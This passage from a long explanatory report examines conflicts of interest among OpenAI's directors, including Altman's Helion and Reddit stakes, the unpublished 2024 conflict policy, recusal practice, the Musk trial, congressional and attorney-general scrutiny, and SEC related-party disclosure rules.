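He could easily recuse himself when Aligned bids for a contract or BlackRock's funds buy shares. Recusing himself from every decision about how much capacity to buy would remove most of the conflict, but would also waste the knowledge OpenAI appointed him for. The board could instead ask him to explain how a deal works, then let other directors decide its size and choose the supplier.

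Even then, he would learn things useful to GIP. If board papers showed that OpenAI wanted 2 gigawatts of capacity in Ohio, where Aligned already has data centres, GIP could buy land and secure grid connections there before OpenAI's plans became public. Ogunlesi's duty of loyalty forbids him from using OpenAI's confidential information that way, and there is no evidence that he has.

### Other directors' employers

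Ogunlesi appears to be the only infrastructure investor among OpenAI's directors as of December 2026. Vélez's Nubank and Vince's BNY have both been OpenAI customers, so each man has an interest in the prices OpenAI charges businesses. Their conflict is milder than Taylor's because AI is only one of many costs for a bank. The OpenAI Foundation did not mention either customer relationship when it announced the two men's appointments.

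Fidji Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart when OpenAI named her a director in March 2024, as NTD reported. The two companies were already working together, as Instacart had been one of the first to offer a ChatGPT plug-in a year earlier. In 2025 she gave up running Instacart to lead OpenAI's applications business. That December, OpenAI and Instacart began letting people buy groceries inside ChatGPT. If Simo still owned Instacart shares, she had a financial interest in that deal as an OpenAI executive, though she was no longer a director.

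## The conflict-of-interest policy of 2024 and how recusal works

OpenAI's board handles all these conflicts under a policy it has not published. On 8 March 2024, the day Altman regained his board seat, OpenAI announced that it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy. It also adopted corporate governance guidelines, created more board committees and set up a hotline for employees and contractors to report problems anonymously. The board gave few details of these changes, according to a Reuters report carried by BusinessLIVE.

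### The WilmerHale review

The changes came at the end of a review of Altman's dismissal. A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers.

According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had described its reasons accurately in its public statement. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This does not fully clear him, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that doesn't require dismissal.

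OpenAI's summary did not mention Altman's investments or the Startup Fund. WilmerHale ruled out concerns about safety, the pace of development, the company's finances, and its statements to investors and customers as reasons for the dismissal, but that list does not include Altman's own finances. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, wrote that the review "lays to rest speculation that Altman was up to something nefarious", but also that it did not explain where the loss of trust had come from. Her second point weakens her first, at least for conflicts of interest. Toner later said that Altman's silence about the Startup Fund was one of her reasons for distrusting him, which is consistent with WilmerHale's finding.

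WilmerHale may well have examined the investments. It looked into issues beyond those raised with the old board, and it briefed the special committee several times. The board announced the stronger policy with the review's results, and Altman gave up the Startup Fund three weeks later. The new directors evidently thought the old rules needed improvement, but OpenAI did not say whether WilmerHale had recommended the changes.

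### From "available upon request" to private

OpenAI used to promise to show its conflict-of-interest rules to anyone who asked. Charities must state in their annual tax returns whether and how they make their governing documents, conflict policy and financial statements available. OpenAI answered "Documents available upon request" in its *Schedule O* for 2018, an attachment to that year's return, and gave the same answer for 2021.

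WIRED tested the promise by requesting the documents in December 2023. In January 2024, it reported that OpenAI had provided only a limited financial statement, and that a spokesperson had said the company stopped giving out other internal documents in 2022. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 changed the answer to "No documents available to the public except as required by law."

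The law requires a charity to release its tax returns and its original application for tax exemption, but not its conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI gave the Associated Press its 2016 application, which listed a $10 million loan from Altman among the charity's assets, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. A loan from a director is a related-party transaction, though this one presumably helped OpenAI get started.

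The returns also describe how OpenAI enforced the policy.

| Tax year | Enforcement | Public access to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The chief operating officer reminded directors and officers of the policy once a year | On request |
| 2021 | The secretary reminded them once a year | On request |
| 2023 | The secretary reminded them once a year | None |
| 2024 | Directors and officers confirm their compliance and fill in a disclosure form every year, and the audit committee oversees the policy | None |

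A yearly reminder is a weak way to enforce a policy, especially against a chief executive. Under the 2016 bylaws that OpenAI filed with California, the president supervises the other officers, including the secretary. Altman was president, so he supervised the secretary who reminded him of the rules.

OpenAI also stated in the 2023 return that directors and officers had to disclose their interests every year. If that rule already applied before Altman's dismissal, and the old directors didn't know that he owned the Startup Fund, then either he left the fund off his disclosure, the form did not ask about it, or nobody passed his answer on to the board.

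### What is known about the 2024 policy

The fullest public description of the new policy is a single paragraph in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. Directors and officers must disclose any potential conflict. Every year they must acknowledge their obligations, confirm that they have complied and complete a disclosure form. The audit committee is "responsible for overseeing the administration" of the policy. The requirement to disclose potential conflicts should reveal interests before anyone proposes a deal.

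It is less clear what the audit committee does with the forms. Overseeing the policy's administration could mean little more than checking that everyone has returned one. But the House Oversight Committee quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the new board had created the audit committee "to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers", including Altman, which sounds more like judging individual cases. The audit committee and a separate transaction committee have approved at least one deal, the purchase of Software Applications in October 2025.

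OpenAI's original 2016 bylaws required an audit committee in any year when the charity's revenue reached $2 million and it had to report to California, but the committee's listed duties concerned the accounts and the outside auditor. The bylaws barred staff from the committee, along with anyone who had "a material financial interest in any entity doing business with this corporation". If that rule still exists and applies to OpenAI's whole business, it excludes Taylor and D'Angelo, who run companies that buy OpenAI's models, but both could serve if it covers only business with the charity itself.

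The old bylaws, like Delaware's statute, did not require recusal. Directors had to follow any conflict policy OpenAI adopted, so any duty to recuse themselves would have to come from that policy.

OpenAI has published neither the old policy nor the new one, and neither is known to have appeared in the Musk trial exhibits. The public therefore doesn't know how large an interest has to be before the rules apply, whether they cover a spouse's investments or a family office, what a recused director must stay out of, or whether the audit committee can order someone to sell. Some of this may come out if OpenAI goes ahead with the stock-market listing it filed for confidentially in June 2026, as Wehner reported. US rules require listed companies to describe how they review and approve related-party transactions.

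### Why the tax returns list no insider deals

A charity must also state in its return whether it did business with a current or former director, a director's relative, or a company in which these people together own more than 35 percent. OpenAI answered no for both 2023 and 2024. In 2024 it made its agreement with Reddit and its first agreement with Helion. Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, and the audit committee had to approve it before filing.

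The answer was probably correct, because the question covers only the charity's own transactions. In 2024 the charity had one employee and spent $7.8 million, nearly all of it on grants, while OpenAI's for-profit companies handled the commercial business. The Reddit agreement alone was worth about 26 times the charity's spending that year. Even if the charity had signed the contracts, Altman's shares alone would not have made Reddit or Helion count under the question, because his stake in each was below 35 percent.

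The charity reported $14.7 million of assets at the end of 2024. A year later, after the restructuring, its OpenAI shares and rights to more shares were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). But OpenAI Group still signs the commercial contracts, so the charity's return can be accurate without disclosing a director's stake in a supplier.

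The same return listed eight of the nine directors as independent, all except Altman. The tax form has its own test for independence, which directors fail if they work for the charity or a related organisation, earn more than $10,000 from either as a contractor, or take part in an insider deal large enough to report. A director who runs an OpenAI customer, such as Sierra or Quora, doesn't automatically fail.

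Directors' fees don't count against independence either. OpenAI reported no pay for its outside directors in 2023, but in 2024 its for-profit side paid the eight independent directors between about $53,000 and $144,000 each. Such fees are normal at large companies and probably matter little to directors as rich as Taylor and D'Angelo, but the fees come from the business these directors supervise.

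### Recusal at each stage of a deal

A large contract usually goes through five stages: someone proposes it, the company chooses a partner, negotiators settle the terms, directors approve them, and managers supervise the contract. At the Musk trial, Altman said his recusal from OpenAI's dealings with Helion covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. As he described it, the recusal applied to the approval stage and perhaps to part of choosing a partner.

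| Stage | What a chief executive can influence | Did Altman's recusal cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Which ideas reach the board, and when | No. He recommended Helion to the board in 2022 |
| Choosing a partner | Whether OpenAI asks rival companies for offers | Only if this was part of "the decision to proceed" |
| Negotiating | The price, and how hard OpenAI pushes for a better one | Not for Reddit, where he joined the talks. For Helion, he promised in March 2026 to stay out |
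| Approving | The vote | Yes |
| Supervising | Whether OpenAI enforces deadlines, renews or cancels | He did not mention it |

The early stages matter because directors can only vote on the deal presented to them. Suppose electricity from a new plant is worth $150 million a year to OpenAI. The chief executive's company offers it for $130 million, and a rival would have charged $100 million, but nobody asked the rival. The directors see a contract that leaves OpenAI $20 million a year better off, so they approve it. They vote honestly on the information they have, but OpenAI pays $30 million a year more than it had to. If the chief executive owns 30 percent of the supplier and the whole difference is profit, his share is $9 million a year.

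The Internal Revenue Service publishes a sample policy for charities that deals with this problem. It lets someone with a financial interest in a deal present it to the board, but that person must then leave for the discussion and the vote. If appropriate, the chair appoints someone without such an interest to look into alternatives, and the board must decide whether it could get a better deal elsewhere with reasonable effort. Under such a policy, Altman could still have recommended Helion in 2022, but the directors would also have had to consider other power companies, which they may have done anyway.

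Directors usually pay less attention to a contract after they approve it. If a supplier is a year late, the buyer might cancel, demand compensation or allow more time, and managers often decide this without a board vote. Helion is trying to build something no company has built, so delays are quite likely. If Altman's recusal ended once directors approved the terms, he could decide how OpenAI should respond to delays by a company in which he owns shares worth billions of dollars.

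One reasonable argument for a narrow recusal is that a chief executive often knows best what the company needs and who can supply it. According to Altman, that was why OpenAI's board wanted him in the Reddit talks. If he had to stay silent about every company he knew well enough to invest in, OpenAI would lose some good ideas. This is a good reason to let him propose a deal and answer questions about it, but a weaker reason to let him negotiate, because he can brief the negotiators beforehand.

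### When the negotiators work for the conflicted person

A chief executive who stays out of negotiations with a supplier still controls the careers of the employees conducting them. Suppose an OpenAI employee could get 5 percent off a $1 billion contract by threatening to walk away. OpenAI would save $50 million, and a chief executive who owned 30 percent of the supplier would lose up to $15 million. He needn't say anything, because the employee can work out that loss and knows who decides on promotions. The supplier's negotiators can also guess that the threat to walk away isn't serious.

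The anonymous hotline helps only a little. An employee could use it to tell the board that Altman had demanded a particular price, but if the employee just bargains less hard than usual, there is no incident to report.

A Delaware case involving Tesla shows what a stronger recusal would require. In 2016 Tesla bought the solar company SolarCity, whose largest shareholder was Elon Musk. Musk had proposed the purchase and took part in the process, although he recused himself from some board discussions and from the vote. Tesla's board did not set up an independent committee to negotiate. After years of litigation, a judge found that Musk had been more involved than a conflicted director should be, but ruled for him because the price was fair.

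In the same year Oracle bought NetSuite, a software company about 40 percent owned by Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison. Ellison stepped aside early, and a committee of independent directors negotiated the price with its own advisers. Shareholders sued over this deal too, but the court found that Ellison had stayed out of it, and Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in January 2025. Musk also won his case, but unlike Ellison he had to prove that the price was fair.

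OpenAI could copy Oracle's method for its largest conflicted deals. The negotiators would report to independent directors throughout the talks, and those directors would evaluate the negotiators' work when OpenAI set their bonuses. This would be too much trouble for a small software subscription, but not for a contract to buy gigawatts of electricity.

### Can recusal work for someone with hundreds of holdings?

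Recusal seems practical for Altman, judging by the number of deals so far, although a common objection is that his stakes in hundreds of startups might force him to leave the room constantly. The court's list had nine companies and the Wall Street Journal counted at least ten, over several years. That amounts to a few decisions a year, which a chief executive can easily sit out.

Most of Altman's holdings are probably too small to matter much. The Journal estimated in 2024 that the whole portfolio was worth at least $2.8 billion. If it contained 400 companies, the average stake would have been worth about $7 million, while his Helion stake alone was worth $1.65 billion at the end of 2025. A $7 million stake would create a milder conflict in almost any single deal than Altman's stake in Helion does.

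The objection is stronger when it concerns information, because the audit committee can act only on interests it knows about. An annual form goes out of date quickly when a director keeps investing. A startup can also change its business, so a director might correctly report a stake in a games company in January and discover in June that the company now sells AI chips. OpenAI requires directors to disclose any potential conflict, which should cover such changes between annual forms, but this depends on an investor with stakes in hundreds of companies noticing them.

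Recusal also works badly when a decision affects a whole industry, as with Ogunlesi and data centres. Any plan to use more electricity helps Helion, and Altman can't sit out those discussions and still do his job. Nell Minow raised the same difficulty about directors with competing AI businesses, and it would remain even if Helion were Altman's only investment.

OpenAI's main defence is that independent directors approve the deals. The best evidence that this works is the reported refusal to invest $500 million in Helion, which Altman had proposed. However, the approving directors may have interests of their own. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign website run by critics of the restructuring, alleges that D'Angelo, as well as Altman and Brockman, owned shares in Cerebras when OpenAI signed its contract of more than $20 billion with the company. It attributes this to evidence from the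 Musk trial. D'Angelo's stake may be as small as Altman's, and OpenAI had enough other directors to approve the contract without either of them, but it has not said who approved it.

Those directors also know what happened to their predecessors. Altman returned in November 2023 after nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned, BusinessLIVE reported. Even a director who is financially independent of Altman could hesitate to provoke another such fight. That hesitation is unlikely to matter for a routine contract, but it could if the board wanted Altman to sell his largest investment.

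Recusal can work only if directors disclose their interests to the board, and the 2024 rules appear to have improved that disclosure. This doesn't help the public much, because OpenAI has been inconsistent about which of Altman's interests it announces.

The directors' confidence in Altman is weaker evidence. When the review ended, Taylor said the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. The directors' opinion deserves some weight because they knew more about WilmerHale's findings than the public does. But they were judging whether Altman should run OpenAI, and they could be right about that and still need to check what OpenAI pays his companies.

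### Blind trusts, divestment and bans

A blind trust is often the first alternative people suggest. The owner hands investments to an independent trustee, who buys and sells without telling the owner what the trust holds. This works well for shares in large listed companies, which the trustee can replace within days, but badly for Helion. Altman would know that his shares had gone into the trust, and the trustee would struggle to sell nearly a third of a private company without his finding out. Because officials know what they put into a trust, their original holdings still count as conflicts under US government ethics rules until the trustee has sold them or they are worth less than $1,000.

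A trust would still take away his votes at Helion, which might be worth doing. But he already left its board in March 2026, and his financial stake is the larger problem.

Selling the shares would remove the financial conflict from future decisions, but it would be expensive. Altman's Helion stake was worth about $4.6 billion on paper at the June 2026 valuation. If he had to accept 25 percent less to sell it quickly, he would lose about $1.15 billion before tax. Government officials who must sell investments can often postpone the capital gains tax, but company executives cannot. Selling gradually over several years would cost less, though he would remain conflicted until the sale was finished.

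OpenAI could let Altman keep his shares and refuse to deal with any company in which a director owns more than, say, 5 percent. This rule would allow the contracts with Cerebras and Stripe, where his stakes are well under 1 percent. It would rule out Helion, and would have ruled out the 2024 agreement with Reddit, in which he owned 8.7 percent. Google had bought similar access to Reddit's posts, so OpenAI would have put itself at a disadvantage to avoid a conflict that a proper recusal could have handled. The case for refusing Helion is much stronger, because Altman's stake is far larger and other companies also want to sell fusion power.

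A ban on new outside investments would be the least burdensome of these measures. OpenAI could limit it to likely suppliers, customers and acquisition targets, and Altman would not have to sell anything. The ban would not affect his existing investment in Helion. It would have to cover spouses and family offices, since Altman's husband invested in Stoke Space through the couple's family office. Even then, it would not cover Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded and helps to direct but owns no shares in.

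## Scrutiny by courts, Congress, attorneys general and securities regulators

OpenAI's board could adopt a stricter recusal rule or ban outside investments at any time, but few outsiders can force it to. Members of the public can't vote out the Foundation's directors and generally can't sue them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can sue, because they protect charitable assets on the public's behalf. Other institutions have narrower powers.

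| Institution | What it can compel | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Records and testimony; through a court, changes at the charity | Set conditions for the October 2025 restructuring |
| Federal trial court in Oakland | Documents, sworn testimony and remedies, but only for the claims before it | Dismissed Musk's main claims as too late in May 2026 |
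| House Oversight Committee | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Asked OpenAI for its conflict policies in May 2026 |
| SEC | Disclosure to investors when a company sells shares to the public | Received OpenAI's confidential draft filing, announced in June 2026 |

The Internal Revenue Service can also audit the charity, but federal law keeps such audits confidential, so outsiders wouldn't normally hear of one.

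### The conditions of October 2025

OpenAI negotiated with California and Delaware over its restructuring because either state could have gone to court to stop it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the plan. She represents the charity's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her announcement lists eight commitments, mostly about safety and the Foundation's control of the business, and none concerns directors' outside interests.

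The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI goes further. Four of its conditions bear on conflicts of interest:

1. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, which rules out employees and managers and otherwise depends on that board's own judgment.
2. OpenAI must have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies. OpenAI Group must also have committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, with only independent directors on them.
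3. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one "current" Foundation director, besides the chair of the safety committee, must serve only on the Foundation's board.
4. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

The second condition keeps Altman off the audit committee, which reportedly reviews his conflicts. But the memorandum doesn't define "robust", and the board decides who is independent. It already considers Taylor and D'Angelo independent, so it could appoint either man to review conflicts much like his own.

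OpenAI had until 28 October 2026 to meet the third condition. Delaware's version requires at least two Foundation directors, including the safety chair, to stay off OpenAI Group's board. Christiano's appointment in September 2026 satisfied that, since he and Kolter both sit only on the Foundation's board. California's version uses the word "current", and if that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count. The purpose is presumably to have directors who can question a contract they did not approve, and he can do that as well as a longer-serving director could. Two people are still a small minority of the Foundation's board.

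California did not require OpenAI to report contracts with directors' companies. OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change in OpenAI Group's mission, a weakening of the Foundation's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. A multibillion-dollar contract with Helion would require no notice. However, the attorney general's office can ask about such contracts in meetings, for which senior OpenAI Group staff must be available every quarter and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year.

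The attorney general's office also kept its ordinary powers under state law to demand records and sworn testimony from a charity, and it generally has ten years to sue over charitable assets. Its agreement not to object to the restructuring depended on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts. If OpenAI had concealed a director's interest that mattered to the review, the state could argue that the agreement no longer held. There is no evidence that this happened.

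Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions across the two states' documents and called the result a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* argued that the measures were weaker, at least on paper, than the nonprofit's former control, but acknowledged that OpenAI had suffered a string of scandals under that control. Although the measures still rely on directors to judge one another, they look better on conflicts of interest than the former control, which did not stop Altman from owning the Startup Fund without the directors' knowledge.

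### Musk v. Altman

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury considered claims that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by misusing assets given for a charitable purpose, and had unjustly enriched themselves by gaining money they had no right to keep. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

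Elon Musk asked the court to remove Altman from the board and undo OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He also sought $150 billion, according to the title of Goldman's (2026) *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, or $134 billion, according to The Decoder (2026).

Altman's investments were evidence for these claims, not a separate claim. Molo used them to attack Altman's credibility, contrasting his holdings in nine companies with his statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. They also gave Altman a possible motive, since someone with stakes in OpenAI's suppliers can profit from its commercial growth without owning its shares.

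Altman's stakes in other companies show that he could gain from a commercial OpenAI, but not that he made it commercial for that reason. OpenAI created its for-profit partnership in 2019, more than three years before he recommended Helion to the board. OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, and that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Goldman gave the time limit as three years, and Musk had sued in 2024. The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

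The jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether anyone had breached a charitable trust and never reached the question about Microsoft, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. OpenAI won, but the jury did not clear Altman of self-dealing. The verdict also doesn't support Musk's response that Altman and Brockman had clearly enriched themselves and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!"

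The ruling also leaves open whether it is too late to challenge Altman's individual deals. Musk's claims were about turning a charity into a business, a process that began years before he sued. OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion in 2024 and its second in March 2026. The time limit for challenging either agreement would normally run from the date of the agreement or its discovery. An attorney general, another director or an OpenAI Group stockholder would be better placed to bring such a case than Musk, whose complaint was about his donations.

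Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported on 26 May that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the trial, on antitrust claims. The appeal would be hard to win if it disputes when Musk knew enough to sue, because appeals courts overturn a trial judge's factual findings only for clear error. Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Even if Musk won the appeal, the likely result would be another trial, not a ruling on Altman's investments.

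The public still learned more about directors' interests from the lawsuit than from any regulator. Altman had never published a list of his holdings in OpenAI's business partners, and Brockman had not disclosed his share of Altman's family office. Both interests became public because a court can compel evidence even in a case that later fails.

### The House inquiry

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026, during the trial. The committee was investigating whether investments by nonprofits artificially inflate the value of companies in which their executives or directors hold shares. Comer said the results could lead to legislation.

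He asked for a briefing by 22 May from OpenAI's chief legal officer, general counsel or another officer responsible for the audit committee. He also requested, by the same date, every document since 2015 relating to the audit committee or to OpenAI's past and present conflict-of-interest policies for directors and officers. The policies would resolve many of the questions that OpenAI's tax returns leave open, such as whether recusal covers negotiations.

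OpenAI could decline the request or negotiate over what to provide, because a letter from a committee chairman does not have the legal force of a subpoena. The committee could then issue a subpoena, and refusing to comply could lead to contempt proceedings. The policies have not become public, though OpenAI may have given material to the committee in private. The inquiry will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the next committee takes it up.

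The letter's account of the facts is weaker than its requests. It relies on press reports and attributes Altman's dismissal to the board's ignorance of his investments, although the directors had several other complaints. It also treats the proposed $500 million investment in Helion as an example of charitable capital raising a startup's value. But the charity had only $14.7 million in assets at the end of 2024, so the money would almost certainly have come from the for-profit business. OpenAI also refused the proposal.

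The charity would still have borne part of any loss. If OpenAI had overpaid for its Helion shares by $280 million, as the price in Helion's June 2026 funding round suggests, the Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI Group would have lost roughly

0.26 × $280 million ≈ $73 million

That is more than nine times what the charity spent in 2024.

### Ten attorneys general write to the SEC

On 12 May 2026, the day Altman testified about his holdings, ten Republican attorneys general led by Austin Knudsen of Montana asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings especially closely. The other nine represented Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest",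 though no court has made such a finding.

They worried most about state pension funds, which they wrote would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). Many pension funds own index funds, which buy shares in every company in a stock-market index. If OpenAI made up 1 percent of an index, a pension fund with $5 billion in a fund tracking that index would own $50 million of OpenAI's shares, regardless of what its managers thought of Altman.

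The attorneys general asked for full disclosure. An index fund that has to buy OpenAI's stock can't use disclosure to decide whether to buy, but disclosure still helps it indirectly. Other investors may pay less for the stock once they know about a conflict, so the fund pays less too. Disclosure also gives shareholders something specific to sue over if they later think OpenAI misled them.

The letter also urged the SEC not to let the alleged misconduct persist after OpenAI goes public. A filing review can't ensure that, because SEC staff check whether a company has disclosed what investors need to know and don't decide whether it is well governed. The SEC can ask a court to bar someone from serving as a director of a listed company, but it must prove a serious violation of securities law.

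State attorneys general opened a separate investigation of OpenAI in June, but it concerns possible harm to users rather than directors' conflicts, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026).

### The unpublished S-1

The ten attorneys general wanted the SEC to examine OpenAI's S-1, the registration statement a company needs before it can sell shares to the public. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had submitted one confidentially. SEC staff can comment on a confidential draft and ask for changes before investors see it. The company must publish the document at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings at which it markets the shares. The SEC normally releases its correspondence with the company after the offering, so outsiders should eventually learn whether its staff asked about Altman's investments.

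OpenAI's IPO has been delayed further since June. Altman said in September that the company would not list in 2026 and that concerns about AI safety made it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Brockman said on 4 November that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (1 December 2026) narrowed the date to the first half of that year and reported that OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

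A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the SEC must make sure investors understand OpenAI's unusual governance and its conflicts of interest. Directors would have a strong personal reason to get the disclosure right, because investors can sue them and the company if an S-1 contains a material misstatement or omission. The directors must then show that they investigated with reasonable care. A director who leaves something off OpenAI's internal form faces less definite consequences.

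### What OpenAI would have to disclose

Item 404 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure rules, covers related-party transactions. Under the version the SEC adopted in 2006, a company must report a deal if the amount exceeds $120,000 and a related person has a material interest in it. Related persons include directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5 percent of the company's voting shares, and their immediate families. The company must name the person, explain the interest, and give the approximate dollar value of both the deal and the person's interest.

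The company must also describe its policy for reviewing reportable deals, including who applies it and by what standard. It must identify any reportable deal that the policy did not require it to review, or for which it did not follow the policy. OpenAI would therefore have to publish part of what the House committee asked for.

Altman owns roughly 30 percent of Helion, and only stakes below 10 percent are usually too small to count toward disclosure. An S-1 covers the last three financial years and the current one. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027 with full accounts for 2026, the period starts in January 2024 and includes both Helion agreements. If OpenAI waits until 2028, the period starts in January 2025, and the company could argue that it no longer has to report the 2024 agreement, especially if the later agreement replaced it.

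Suppose the agreements committed OpenAI to buy $1 billion of electricity. The rule ignores the supplier's costs and profit, so a simple estimate of Altman's interest would be

0.30 × $1 billion = $300 million

If OpenAI has only a right to buy power and has promised no money, its lawyers could argue that the deal does not exceed the $120,000 reporting threshold. That argument would be risky, because investors would very likely want to know about a right to buy 50 gigawatts from the chief executive's company.

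### Stock-exchange tests of independence

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq don't count a director as independent if they have worked for the company in the past three years. Altman would therefore not qualify, as he already doesn't under the California memorandum. The exchanges are mainly concerned with independence from management, so they don't treat owning shares as disqualifying in itself, which is almost the reverse of OpenAI's 2019 rule.

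The exchanges' rules differ more over directors who run a company that is a customer or supplier. Each exchange sets a limit on annual payments between the two companies and covers the past three years. For Taylor, the limit depends on which exchange OpenAI chooses. The last row of the table uses OpenAI's 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion and assumes that Sierra has revenue of $200 million.

| | New York Stock Exchange | Nasdaq |
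|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Percentage limit, if higher | 2 percent of the other company's revenue | 5 percent of the revenue of whichever company receives the money |
| Limit on Sierra's payments to OpenAI | $4 million | $650 million |

If Sierra paid OpenAI $10 million a year for its models, Taylor would fail the New York test but easily pass Nasdaq's payment test. Nasdaq's rules would also require OpenAI's directors to find that he has no relationship that would interfere with his independent judgment. Sierra's actual payments are not public, but an S-1 would probably disclose them. The 10 percent exception for shareholdings would not apply to Taylor, because he also runs Sierra.

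Taylor might keep his board seat even if he failed the independence test. Both exchanges require most directors to be independent, but they exempt a "controlled company", in which one holder has more than half the votes for directors. OpenAI Group probably qualifies, since the Foundation appoints its whole board. The California memorandum would still require an independent majority, but the board would use its own judgment to decide who is independent, rather than a payment limit. The exchanges' exemption doesn't cover the audit committee, whose members must all meet the exchange's test and a stricter federal one. Under the New York rule, a $10 million customer relationship would therefore keep Taylor off that committee.

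### What a listing would leave hidden

The 10 percent exception would leave out some of the deals that attracted the most attention at the trial. Altman held 8.7 percent of Reddit when OpenAI agreed to license Reddit's content, so OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report that deal even though he joined the negotiations. The Cerebras contract would probably be exempt too, which makes some sense because Altman's stake was so small. Exempting the Reddit deal is harder to justify, because his shares were worth more than $600 million.

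Failed proposals would also stay private, though they can reveal more about a conflict than the deals a board approves. Item 404 covers only completed deals and those a company is currently considering, so OpenAI would not have to report that Altman had asked it to invest $500 million in Helion, or that he had approached Stoke Space.

Even for a deal it must report, OpenAI would not have to disclose who first suggested it, whether anyone asked a rival supplier for a price, or how much the announcement raised the value of a director's shares. Companies can also often black out prices in the contracts they file. The rule covers only transactions, so it would not apply to a director who learns OpenAI's plans while running a competitor, or to Ogunlesi's interest in high rents for data centres across the industry.
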